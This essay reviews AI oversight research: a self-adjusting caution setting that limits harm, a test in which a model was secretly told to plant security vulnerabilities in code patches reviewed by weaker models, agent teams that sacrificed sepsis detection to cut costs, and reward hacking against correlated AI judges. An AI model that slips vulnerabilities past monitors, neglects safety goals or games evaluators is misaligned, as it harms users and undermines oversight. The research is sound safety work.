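Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, end the chain with a formula. Their system chooses among an agent's possible actions, one of which is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers rate each action, and the system selects the one with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × concern

The agent itself estimates the usefulness. Concern is the total difference between the overseers' ratings of the action and their ratings of the fallback. The number λ sets how cautious the system is, so it is a safety setting, and the system adjusts it after every action:

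new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the highest acceptable rate of harm, η controls the speed of adjustment, and the loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful action.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α, even if an opponent chooses the situations the agent faces. The proof assumes that the system finds out whether each action did harm, that the fallback is harmless, and that the overseers rate every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback. If all the overseers give a harmful action exactly the same ratings as the fallback, concern is zero and no value of λ can stop the action.

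In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches (proposed code changes) for each of 300 real software problems. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch alongside four randomly chosen files. The simplest patch, which never contained a planted vulnerability, was the fallback.

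| Arrangement | Vulnerable patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Limit of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Limit of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Limit of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to each limit, which is impressive for weak overseers. It is less clear whether the trade was worthwhile, since with a limit of 5%, the system solved seven more problems than the fallback alone but accepted 15 vulnerable patches. The method did better on a text adventure game in which players can lie, steal or hurt others. With a limit of 10%, it cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9% of moves, and the agent's average reward fell only from 54 to 49.

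The formula adjusts only λ, and only to match harm to its limit. Nobody approves each change, but anyone can check the formula, so the chain of overseers ends there. As harmless actions accumulate, the formula also reverses any tightening it has made, but a vulnerable patch stays in the software until someone removes it.

The main weakness is that the system needs accurate information about harm. In the software test, it learned after each choice whether the patch had contained a planted vulnerability. A real company would depend on reports, and outsiders have reasons to hide successful attacks. If the reports covered only half of the harmful actions, the system could keep reported harm at 5% while the true rate was 10%. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that accurate reports may be scarce, and that a limit on the long-run rate of harm is poorly suited to rare disasters.

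### Who takes responsibility in a team of agents

More reviewers can also make each one less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

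Teams mostly made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, involving a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so capability alone does not predict how a team will behave.

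Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement. These are the average improvements over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Manager writes a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One programmer is the safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
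| Safety document and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety document stated what the whole system had to achieve, and the manager shared it with every programmer. The safety lead could change any file and had to make sure the finished program met the safety goal. Using both was the most reliable remedy, while either alone worked unevenly across models and tasks. The researchers also tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything. These reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

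The transcripts suggest why. Agents in teams kept to their own part, so they were less likely to test the whole program on real data and less likely to fix the harm when they found it. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding and fixing accounted for about three quarters of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. The document seems to have worked by making every agent more cautious. The safety lead ran on the same model as the other agents and probably shared their blind spots, but it still helped because the main problem was that no agent was looking at the whole system.

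The manager acted somewhat like a configuring system when it wrote the document, because it was writing safety rules for other agents. This is encouraging evidence that an AI system can write useful rules when people tell it to. But the document only advised the programmers and could not block anything, the researchers had already set the 95% goal, and no agent in the team was trying to evade the rules. If a company gave a safety lead the power to change its guardrail, one agent would be responsible for the whole, but the company would also have another configuring system to check.

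### From judging actions to setting controls

Except for those on the self-tuning caution setting and the safety document, these experiments are about judging answers, actions or pieces of work. Errors in a safety setting have a different pattern of consequences. Suppose the email guardrail checks 10,000 messages. An overseer with a 1% chance of misjudging each message makes about 100 errors, and the company will probably notice some of them early. A configuring system with a 1% chance of choosing a setting that gets every message wrong also causes 100 errors on average, but it causes none 99 times out of 100 and 10,000 the other time. A short trial of the configuring system would almost certainly find nothing wrong, and the two systems would count as equally safe under a limit on the average rate of harm.

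The risk grows with each change to the controls. Engels and colleagues consider oversight that must succeed repeatedly, where one failure is permanent. If each round fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in k rounds is (1 − p)^k. If the guardrail is changed once a day, with a 1% chance each time that a harmful change gets through, the chance of no failure falls below half after 69 days. But a company can reverse a harmful setting, so a failure need not be permanent.

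A configuring system may also try many settings and keep the one its overseers rate highest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses this kind of search when AI judges score responses. Averaging several judges' scores cancels their individual errors but leaves the errors they share, and the search tends to find options that those shared errors overrate. If nine judges' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.4, averaging reduces the typical error by about a third, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent. The paper also proves that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, however much the judges agree or disagree. Finding one requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

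Tests with known answers can often provide an outside measure of how well guardrail settings work. Settings also change far less often than messages arrive, so a company can take hours to test a change that will affect thousands of decisions.
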